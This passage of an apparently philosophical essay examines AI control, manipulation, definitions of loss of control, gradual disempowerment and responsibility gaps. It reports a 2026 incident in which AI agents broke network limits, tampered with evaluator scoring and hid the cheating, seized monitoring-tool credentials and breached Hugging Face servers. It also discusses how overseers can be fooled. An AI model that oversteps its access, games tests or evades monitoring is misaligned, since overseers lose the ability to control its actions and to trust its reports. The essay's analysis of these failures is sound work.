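Others reject the second premise because Diana intended Ernie to act as he does, whereas nobody intends an ordinary person's whole life. They can use Dennett's distinction between determining an outcome and controlling it, which Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* illustrates with dice. In a deterministic world, the movements of someone's hand determine how the dice land, but the thrower doesn't control the result. Likewise, people in a deterministic world without Diana would be determined but not controlled. This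 reply is harder to defend because Diana does nothing after creating the zygote. Babcock and McShea contrast a swimmer dragged out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Ernie resembles the second swimmer because his own wants and reasoning move him. Those who call him unfree therefore have to explain how Diana's intention makes his wants less his own.

The argument also has logical problems. Kearns (2012), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines four ways of reading it and concludes that none threatens compatibilism. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, argues that the original conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Even if nobody in a deterministic universe is free, determinism may not be the reason. Similarly, nobody in a dark basement in Madrid can see the sea, but they couldn't see it with the light on either. Mele has since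 weakened the conclusion by dropping the claim that determinism is what takes freedom away.

Dennett distrusted stories of this kind. In Big Think's *Daniel Dennett Dissects a Bad Thought Experiment*, he warns that names in thought experiments can mislead, and mentions a case by Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen in which evil scientists design a man called Mr. Puppet to live a life of crime. Mr. Puppet is as rational as anyone else. Dislike of Diana may similarly explain some of the reluctance to call Ernie free.

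Diana both predicts and steers what Ernie does, but someone could predict it without steering him. If ordinary parents had conceived Ernie, a second goddess who knew everything Diana knows could write down what he would do in 30 years. Nothing in his life would depend on what she wrote, so anyone who thinks this Ernie is unfree has to blame determinism rather than her knowledge. Diana's choice of zygote does change what happens, and since she foresaw all of it, she is easier to blame than a designer whose system has effects nobody foresaw.

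### A master who never interferes

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody else has control over their choices, and that someone who can interfere at will has such control even while letting every choice pass. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. On Pettit's view, the slave is still unfree. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald indulges nearly all her wishes, but law and custom would let him refuse any of them.

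Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a power doesn't make anyone unfree if nobody uses it or is at all likely to use it. Kramer imagines a giant who could subdue everyone in a nearby village but wants only to live alone in the hills. It would be strange to say that he controls the villagers. Carter and Kramer agree that real masters usually reduce freedom even without interfering, because their subjects have to flatter them and watch what they say. A slave may be able to speak frankly or keep his master's favour, but he often can't do both. Pettit would answer that the villagers are safe only because the giant happens to have a mild character, and that free people don't depend on such luck.

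Under the engineering tests of control, Pettit is right about some masters and his critics are right about the giant. If Torvald would stop Nora as soon as she displeased him, he controls her choices within limits, and a disturbance would reveal that control. The giant would not respond to any disturbance in the village, so he has power over the villagers but does not control them. Pettit could accept this and still say that it is bad to live under such power.

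This argument does not depend on prediction. A master who predicts that his slave will do what he wants has less reason to interfere, but the slave would be just as dependent on a master who never made predictions. The street forecaster has no will of its own, so the city is more like the master. If officials can change any street's number whenever they like, even a shopkeeper with a good forecast depends on their goodwill. On Pettit's view, requiring them to give reasons and hear appeals would make her freer even if no number ever changed.

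### Prediction without interference

Accurately predicting what a person will do does not by itself limit their choices. A woman may know her brother so well that she can always tell what he will order in a restaurant, but he still orders what he wants. Similarly, a bank's prediction that a borrower will default doesn't change her options until the bank acts on it by refusing the loan.

*Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which doesn't require being unpredictable. But people need some privacy of thought to protect themselves from anyone who would control them. A footballer who always shoots penalties to the left is as free as one who varies them, but he scores less often because goalkeepers can act on the pattern. Publishing a street forecast is also an act, so the city's list may be harmful even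 though prediction alone is not.

### Hypernudges

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any options or changing their cost much. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The legal scholar Yeung (2017) argues in *‘Hypernudge’* that systems built on personal data have made nudging far more powerful. A hypernudge continuously adjusts how choices are presented to a person, using data about her, her surroundings and trends across the population.

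Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, and never changes. The app doesn't force anyone to follow its directions, but when a driver ignores one, it calculates a new route from her position and the current traffic. According to Yeung, a system like the app runs a complete control loop by gathering information, setting a standard and changing behaviour to meet it.

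A feedback loop's effect on a person's autonomy depends largely on whose aim it serves. When a driver misses a turn, a navigation app reroutes her to the destination she chose. A social media feed can instead serve the company's aim of keeping users on the site. Yeung reports that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined what people saw. Facebook earned more from advertising the longer users stayed. If a user grows bored and the feed responds with whatever is most likely to keep her there, it is correcting for her decision to leave.

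The experiment that moved Google's top result down one place showed that small changes in presentation can have large effects. A single change by Facebook can also affect millions of users at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. In one experiment, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotional posts changed what they wrote. The company said these users had consented by accepting its terms of service.

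Yeung doubts that consent of this kind solves the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Consenting to data collection is also different from consenting to be deceived. Yeung imagines Facebook announcing in its terms that the feed will favour certain political candidates. Users who object could leave, but most would never read the announcement.

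### When influence becomes manipulation

On one account, influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's reasoning. Yeung uses this idea to criticise nudges that exploit mental shortcuts, since an autonomous decision is one that a person can justify with reasons she accepts. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark". For example, if a cafeteria positions fruit so that more people choose it, a sign at the door explaining this would make the nudge more honest but probably weaker.

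Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. This definition fits many online cases but leaves out a father who openly sulks until his daughter cancels her holiday. Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers the father as well. It says that a person manipulates someone by trying to make them believe, want or feel something that falls short of what the manipulator regards as appropriate. The father does this because he tries to make his daughter feel guilty when he knows she has nothing to feel guilty about.

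These accounts disagree about the system that published a forecast of 75 percent to keep a street's chance of thriving at 70 percent. A shopkeeper who relies on the forecast may reason perfectly well, in which case nothing has bypassed her reasoning. But she has formed a false belief, and on Noggle's account city officials manipulated her if they knew this and wanted it. If the system found this method by itself and nobody noticed, it is unclear whether anyone manipulated her, because the system may have no view about what she ought to believe. The choice of definition matters in practice because European Union law bans some manipulative AI.

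By contrast, an honest forecast can steer people without manipulating them, even when it comes true partly because they believe it. If the city publishes 50 percent and the street's chance is then 50 percent, shopkeepers have a true belief and a good reason to act on it. They might still object that the city could have published a different number that would also have come true.

### Whether all social life steers people

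One can object that such steering is nothing special, because people steer one another all the time. Parents shape their children's tastes, and a shop that cuts its prices draws customers from its neighbours. Yeung acknowledges that other people's actions limit everyone's options. She borrows the example of someone who takes the last seat at a bar. The next customer has to stand or drink elsewhere, but nobody thinks that customer has been wronged.

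Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner a sense of "control" in which A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. All such cases would then count as control. A published forecast would control a street whenever the street's prospects reliably rose and fell with it, and the weather would control umbrella sales. The objection is right that this kind of control can't be what threatens autonomy, since no one has ever lived without it.

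Yeung replies partly by pointing to the scale of hypernudging and the great inequality between companies and users. She also draws on scholars who reject the idea that the self is separate from its surroundings and argue that technologies help form their users. This argument makes hypernudging seem more serious, but it also strengthens the objection. If surroundings always form the self, a company can't be at fault merely for helping to form it, and critics need some other way to tell good influences from bad ones.

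A better test of control is whether a person is being steered, through feedback, toward someone else's aim. The stranger who takes the last seat at the bar limits another customer's choice, but he doesn't care where she goes next. Suppose instead that he wants her to go home, so he follows her location on his phone and takes the last seat in every bar she tries before she can reach it. By the third bar he is controlling her evening, even though he never speaks to her and has as much right to each seat as anyone else.

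## What "beyond control" can mean

If an AI system steers people toward someone else's aim, they may want someone to correct it or switch it off. Whether anyone can do so depends on who tries, what they want to change, when they try, and what they are willing to give up, so describing the system only as "beyond control" is incomplete.

### Whose control, over what, when and at what cost

The forecasting system is beyond the control of a shopkeeper on Canal Street, but the supplier's engineers can rewrite it and the city officials can withdraw the list.

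People can also control a system in one respect and not in another. The city controls the system's purpose, because it can change the definition of thriving. It may not control the system's conduct, if nobody at city hall knows how to correct a bad forecast. It has little control over the effects, because private banks decide what to do with the numbers. It controls shutdown, because it can stop publishing, but the effects may continue if banks go on lending by last year's list.

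Control also depends on timing. An official could hold back a doubtful forecast in December, but by March the banks have set their loan prices and a grocer has signed a ten-year lease on Station Road. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring that someone can step in while doing so can still change the outcome. If nobody can reverse a decision, it can be controlled only before it is made.

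The last detail is how much disruption switching the system off would cause. In the list's first year, the city could drop it and hardly anyone would notice. Ten years later, the banks may have dismissed the staff who used to visit streets and judge them, so the off switch would still work, but using it would halt small-business lending for months.

People can check the shopkeeper's complaint once it includes these details. For example, the shopkeeper might say that since March, city officials have been unable to stop banks from using Canal Street's forecast except by suspending small-business loans for six months.

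### Uncontrolled, hard to control and uncontrollable

A tap left running in an empty house is uncontrolled, but anyone with a key could turn it off. A river in flood is hard to control, though engineers with enough money and warning may manage it. Last year's rainfall is uncontrollable in principle, because no amount of money or skill could change it. A neighbour's car is under someone else's control.

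People call all of these "beyond control", although they need different remedies. If nobody checks the street forecasts, the city can appoint someone to check them. If the software is too complicated to correct, the city can pay for better tools or use a simpler system. If the supplier can correct it and the city can't, the city needs a different contract, not better engineering. Only a system that is uncontrollable in principle would leave the city with no choice except whether to use it.

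### What current definitions of loss of control require

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a loss of control scenario as one in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes it, regaining control must instead be "either extremely costly or impossible".

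The new wording covers different cases. If people could stop a system only by a method nobody has thought of yet, there is no clear path to stopping it, even if the method would be cheap. A system that everyone knows how to stop, but only by shutting down a country's power grid, has a clear path at an extreme cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* supports the narrower definition because it reserves the term for catastrophes, which need a different kind of emergency response from ordinary failures.

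The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about what people lose. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition of loss of control, which is the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists possible sources of such risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. All of these are things a model might do. The list doesn't mention what an organization might do, such as a bank dismissing all the staff who could do the work without the model, although its wording allows for other sources.

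The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members were appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a similar definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). It says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This could mean that they have lost all three abilities, or that they have lost any one of them. Under the first, stricter reading, a system with a working off switch would never qualify.

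California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, separates serious losses of control from minor ones by the harm they cause or could cause, rather than by how hard it would be to regain control. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but it doesn't define the term. It also counts a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control as a source of catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage.

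| Definition | Whose control | In what respect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's | Not specified | No clear path |
| The same report, 2026 | Anyone's | Not specified | Extremely costly or impossible |
| EU code of practice | Humans' | Directing, modifying, shutting down | Not specified |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans' | Directing, constraining, stopping | Not specified |
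| SB 53 | The developer's or user's, in its account of catastrophic risk | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chin and colleagues | A particular person's or group's | Setting and achieving their own goals | A matter of degree |

The definitions lead to different conclusions even in simple cases. If thieves steal a model and run it for their own purposes, the Safety Report's definition doesn't apply, because the thieves control the model. For Chin and colleagues, the developer has lost control and the thieves have gained it.

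Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions and found them too varied to combine into one. One of the main disagreements was over whether people can regain control. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the playbook itself distinguishes three levels. A deviation causes harm below the level of a national emergency, a bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and a strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. *Signals in the Noise* also quotes an AI policy specialist who thinks the term covers a "very wide spectrum". Examples include the end of human government and, technically, a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards.

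### Gradual disempowerment

*Signals in the Noise* adds that people can lose control gradually, through drift and dependency, without any single event that anyone could report. Chin and colleagues, who define control by the goals people can achieve, point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest. Similarly, restraining an AI system may not be enough to get people what they need.

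The best-known argument of this kind is Kulveit and colleagues' (2025) account of gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary, small steps in the use of AI leave people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", because incentives draw the economy, culture and the state away from what people prefer. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat people reasonably well. The argument is that this reason weakens if AI does more of the work.

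In the example city, shops might at first provide most of the council's business taxes. Automated warehouses then replace many of them, until the shops provide only a twentieth. The council now worries much less than before when a shopkeeper threatens to close, even though no system has disobeyed anyone and each company that moved to a warehouse had an ordinary commercial reason.

The four details are unusual in this case. Most of the population loses control over the combined effects of all the systems, even though each system's operators still control it and can switch it off. The loss is gradual and becomes harder to reverse each year.

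This argument is about incentives, and its conclusion depends on whether anything else keeps institutions responsive. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, because their governments can manage without taxing citizens heavily. Saudi Arabia's citizens have little say in how they are governed, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Voters who still have power when their labour loses its value may be able to keep that power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could act, and propose measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human influence.

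### Whether control could be impossible

Some writers think sufficiently advanced AI would be uncontrollable in principle. In an essay for Daily Philosophy, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that such systems "could never be fully controlled". He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they spend money on it. Nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI is solvable.

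That is a fair complaint about research priorities, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it's impossible. Elsewhere, Yampolskiy argues more directly, using the case of an obedient AI that is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has carried out the order. So no system can follow every order. But this paradox counts only against complete control, since armies control their soldiers well enough to win battles even though a soldier could be given the same order.

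His example of a self-driving car raises a more practical difficulty. If a passenger shouts "Stop!" on a motorway, obeying at once may cause a crash, so a car that waits for a safe place to stop protects her better but gives her less direct control. The more a system uses its own judgement about what people really want, the less their orders determine what it does.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues mathematically that no program can always determine correctly whether running another program would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Take a harmless program, T, and build a new one that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether T finishes. The checker therefore can't exist, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine,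 for every program, whether it finishes, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must handle every possible program. Someone who wants to run a particular program can design it to be easy to check. For example, it is easy to see that a program that prints 200 percentages and then stops will stop. A checker can also return "don't know", and its owner can refuse to run any program that gets this answer. Turing's result means that a reliable checker must sometimes return it, so the owner will reject some harmless programs. An off switch, such as a timer that cuts the power after an hour, works even if nobody can predict what the program will do next.

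The objection also has limits. Developers train today's large models instead of writing them line by line, and they don't design them to be easy to check. It's also hard to define harm precisely enough for a program to test for it. Even if an engineer proved that the street system prints 200 numbers between 0 and 100 and does nothing else, the proof wouldn't show what will happen on Canal Street, because that depends on what bankers do with the numbers.

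### Overseers who depend on the system

Even a perfectly reliable off switch requires somebody to use it. That person has to notice a problem, judge it serious and act. A system that supplies the person's information and options can affect all of these steps without tampering with the switch.

Suppose again that a street's chance of thriving is 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the city publishes the forecast *p*. To guard against bad forecasts, the city decides to drop any system whose average squared error exceeds 0.2. One system forecasts 50 percent for all 200 streets, and about 100 of them thrive. Another forecasts 100 percent for half of the streets and 0 percent for the other half. About 90 streets in the first half and 10 in the second thrive, so the total is again about 100.

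The city drops the cautious system, which has an average error of 0.25, and keeps the other, which has an error of 0.10, even though that system's forecasts have made 100 streets likely to fail. The system hasn't deceived anyone or resisted correction. The officials read accurate reports and applied their rule properly, and by doing so they kept the system that was steering what happened in the city.

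Later steps can also fail. An official who suspects a problem may ask which streets need attention and get a list ranked by the same system. If she decides to act, she may find that every plan she has been given uses the system's forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a passive loss of control in which delegated decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or nobody has an incentive to provide it. In the street example, oversight fails even though the decisions are slow and the numbers are public.

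Measuring outcomes independently would catch any false reports, but it doesn't reveal what would have happened under different forecasts. In this case, surveyors who counted open shops without using the system would find 100 thriving streets under either system and confirm that the bolder forecasts had come true.

The city could test whether the forecasts do damage by withholding some of them. It could pick 20 streets at random from those the system rated at 0 percent and publish nothing about them. If a street with no published forecast has an even chance of thriving, about 10 of the 20 will thrive, compared with about 2 in a similar group whose forecasts the city published. That difference would be strong evidence that the forecasts were doing damage. The test would take three years, and the comparison would be less clear if the unlisted streets gained shops at the expense of the listed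 ones.

Rival forecasters can help, but one that sees the published list will probably agree with it, since the forecasts do come true. It would be more useful to ask several forecasters, before publication, what would follow from each possible number. If they answered honestly, officials would learn that they could make either a high or a low forecast come true, so the decision was partly theirs. Hudson's proposal to score forecasters against one another would reduce their incentive to hide this. But forecasters that learned from the same data may all make the same mistake.

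These checks are useful only if someone acts on the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is the ability to monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. They recommend testing stops in advance and admire the stock exchange rule that halts trading once prices have moved by a fixed amount. Because the exchange sets the threshold beforehand, nobody has to be persuaded to halt trading during a panic. The city could do something similar by letting the list lapse every few years unless the council voted to renew it.

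### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, OpenAI's staff could have stopped a group of AI agents but for weeks saw no reason to. Between May and July, agents in cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

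OpenAI's staff had some early warning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and copy four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they also obtained the credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

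Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police without knowing where the attack came from. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. In late August it published a technical report, along with an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

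In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) describes how much OpenAI missed. The company took a week to realise that its own agents were carrying out the attack. More than 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how to tamper with the test's automatic scoring so that it wouldn't detect their cheating. Hugging Face repelled them only because many of the agents ceased to exist. METR and Redwood couldn't establish why, but thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' tests without knowing what the agents were doing.

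Hugging Face's staff could defend their servers but had no way to switch off the attacking agents. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI's staff could have switched them off at any time. They had chosen the agents' task, but they lost control of what the agents did and of its effects on another company. The loss was temporary, lasting weeks, and interrupting a test in June would have done little harm compared with the breach that followed.

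If METR and Redwood's guess is right, ending the tests stopped much of the attack by luck. Someone who turns off the lights on her way to bed may cause a burglar downstairs to give up, but she hasn't controlled the burglary. In Shepherd's terms, OpenAI's success wouldn't have carried over to similar circumstances, because nobody was responding to the attack. Being able to shut something down gives people control over a particular danger only if they would shut it down because of that danger.

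Shutting down a run also didn't change how the agents behaved in the next one. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using and deleted their improvised message board. Once testing resumed, the agents made a new board within days.

Under the 2026 Safety Report's definition, this was not a loss of control scenario, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost. Booth quotes observers who call it the first real case of loss of control. The UN panel more cautiously calls it one of the clearest warnings yet of one possible route to loss of control. In September it concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. It found that stopping the agents did not assure that people could keep control of more capable ones. The panel didn't estimate how likely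 a severe loss of control is.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that talk of rogue agents could hamper the official inquiries, including investigations by a US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission. The facts partly support these critics. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and its staff let the tests continue after two warnings.

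But the panel did acknowledge that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, a tendency that better corporate oversight alone wouldn't remove. OpenAI has moved toward the same view. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, and later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

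The investigation showed how overseers can come to depend on AI. The agents left so many records that the investigators needed other AI models to analyse them. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Kahn notes this also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor the written reasoning of the models it tests. He prefers precautions companies take against dishonest employees, such as limiting what they can access and watching the network for unusual activity, because these work without anyone knowing what the employee is thinking.

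### Whether more control is always better

Chin and colleagues discuss two philosophers who have asked whether losing control is always something to avoid. Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that the value of control depends on who controls what. People admire self-control, and many philosophers think it is good in itself, but controlling another person, as a slave owner does, is wrong even when it makes everyone safer.

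Nyholm applies both ideas to AI. When a hospital uses an AI system to pursue its own aims, the system is in a sense an extension of the hospital, and controlling it is like self-control. A robot that looks and behaves like a person is more troubling. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks complete control over such a robot would symbolize something deeply wrong, while leaving it uncontrolled could be dangerous. He would mostly avoid the dilemma by building humanlike robots only when there is a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

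Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that hardly anyone wants complete control over anything. Even a jealous man who decides whom his girlfriend may meet doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. People want considerable control, and Vacek argues that having this over another person is often acceptable. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class, and a manager may check that her staff do their work. But neither may choose the other person's friends or religion, because their roles don't extend that far. Nyholm would therefore have to explain why controlling a humanlike robot resembles the jealous boyfriend's behaviour more than the teacher's.

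Vacek's point about roles also applies to systems that look nothing like people. The mayor should be able to close the forecasting office if its work does more harm than good. But if she could also raise Station Road's number before an election, the forecasts would be less useful to the people who rely on them. Many countries don't let ministers control official statistics for this reason. A well-run forecasting office might deliberately put its numbers beyond the mayor's control while leaving her the power to shut it down.

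## Moral responsibility for outcomes nobody chose or foresaw

Suppose Canal Street has emptied although nobody lied, broke a rule or ignored a warning. The supplier built a good system, the city published honest forecasts, and bankers and shopkeepers used them sensibly. The forecast of 30 percent was accurate, but a forecast of 80 percent would have been accurate too, because it would have attracted enough loans and tenants to come true. The traders who lost their businesses want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame in cases like this.

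### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion. In general, the user is responsible for a machine if it works as its manual describes, and otherwise the manufacturer is.

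Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adjust themselves to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this particular wait. A better programmer couldn't have prevented every such wait, because lifts that learn by trial and error have to make some errors.

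Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers neither controlled nor predicted this decision. The commander's orders influenced it but didn't determine it. Sparrow thinks that only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, and the weapon can't be punished because it can't suffer.

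The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who make and use a learning system neither control its particular outputs nor can foresee them.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm that those outputs cause.

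Sparrow and Matthias draw different lessons from the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, and that morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

The argument seems to fit the street forecasts. The supplier's engineers chose how to train the system, but neither they nor anyone at city hall chose the 30 percent forecast for Canal Street.

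### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits a cyclist, but people still blame him because he could control whether he drank before driving. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that blame can also be traced to a different person. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for a crash that happens while its owner is driving. Similarly, a negligent engineer may be to blame when a self-driving car crashes. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility for such harms to the people who decided to delegate the task to a machine.

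If tracing works, people can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't control when it happened. But tracing leads to blame only if there was something wrong with the earlier choice. The drunk driver should have known that drinking makes a crash more likely. If the city's officials took expert advice, tested the system on old data and had no reason to think that banks would rely on it so heavily, their decision was reasonable and tracing doesn't lead to blame.

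### Responsibility for a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) describes a killer who has two victims at his mercy and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but this doesn't excuse him, because he controls whether one dies.

Himmelreich argues that a military commander can be in a similar position. Suppose she orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. On his definition, she controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations if she gave a certain order, and in none of them if she didn't. She doesn't control whether the weapon bombs a particular vehicle, since it might have attacked another. But nothing will be bombed unless she sends the weapon out, so she controls whether people in the region face the risk of being bombed, and she can be responsible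 for imposing that risk.

This reply accepts that responsibility requires control but changes what people are responsible for. The city's officials controlled whether to publish a list that was likely to draw trade away from some of the 200 streets, even though they didn't control whether Canal Street got a low number.

A person can be responsible for a risk without deserving blame. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. If the attempt was reasonable, she isn't to blame. People can still ask her to explain it, though, and she may owe the families an apology.

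The view also implies, uncomfortably, that the traders' actual losses make no difference to how much blame officials deserve. Suppose two cities publish equally risky lists with equal care. In one city the low-rated streets empty, while in the other a new railway line saves them. If officials are responsible only for the risk, both groups deserve the same blame.

### Taking responsibility without control

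People sometimes take responsibility for things they don't control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, give the example of a resident who is upset about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She can't lower the speed limit or install traffic lights, so nobody could fairly assign her the task of making the streets safe. She can still take it on, for example by organising her neighbours or running for the city council. Van de Poel and Sand think this is reasonable if she has good reason to believe she can gain the control she needs.

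Her responsibility concerns the future, but the traders on Canal Street are asking about the past. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, even if nothing else connects that person to its actions. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility simply by declaring it, much as they can give permission by consenting. Kiener thinks they can make themselves answerable this way even after the harm has happened.

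Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that the designers of autonomous systems ought to take responsibility for outcomes they neither chose nor foresaw, because their own agency is closely connected to what the systems do. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but it would be strange for her to treat the damage as no concern of hers, as a passer-by could.

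These proposals would give the traders someone to question, but not someone who deserves blame. If the mayor made a reasonable decision and later announces that she takes responsibility for Canal Street, she commits herself to explaining what happened and perhaps to putting it right, but that doesn't make her decision a bad one. An organisation might also pay somebody to accept the blame while the people who made the decisions keep their jobs.

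### How much people need to foresee

Suppose an engineer builds a driverless vehicle, makes no effort to find out what could go wrong, and sends it onto the road. It injures several bystanders in a way she couldn't have predicted. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) thinks the engineer is clearly to blame. She didn't need to foresee the particular accident to know that an untested vehicle might hurt someone.

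If this is right, a responsibility gap can exist only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then asks for an example of behaviour that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if the machine were autonomous. He has not found one, and he thinks those who believe in the gap should explain when it occurs.

The remaining cases look like accidents. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, and he doesn't treat this as a threat to morality. It isn't obvious why a learning machine built and used with care should be different.

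Matthias could reply that the number of such cases matters. Suppose careless people now cause half the accidents in some industry, and carefully built machines will soon cause nearly all of them. Each accident might be as blameless as the loss of the Mars vehicle, but people could reasonably be unhappy about living with so much harm that nobody has to regret causing.

Königs is less worried, because people would still deserve blame for carelessness and so would still have a reason to take care. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This disagreement is mostly about words, since Königs says that if gaps are problems by definition, he would deny that there are any.

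His standard is useful for judging the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen or foreseen it, but the staff let the tests continue after two warnings. If that was careless, the attack didn't fall into a responsibility gap, however unpredictable the agents were.

The standard also gets harder to meet over time. When the city published its first list, officials might have assumed that, like a weather forecast, it wouldn't affect what it predicted, although economists had known since 1928 that published forecasts can. By the fourth list, three years later, they could have checked whether money had followed the numbers, and if they didn't, they can't claim that nobody could have known.

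### Whether the system could share the blame

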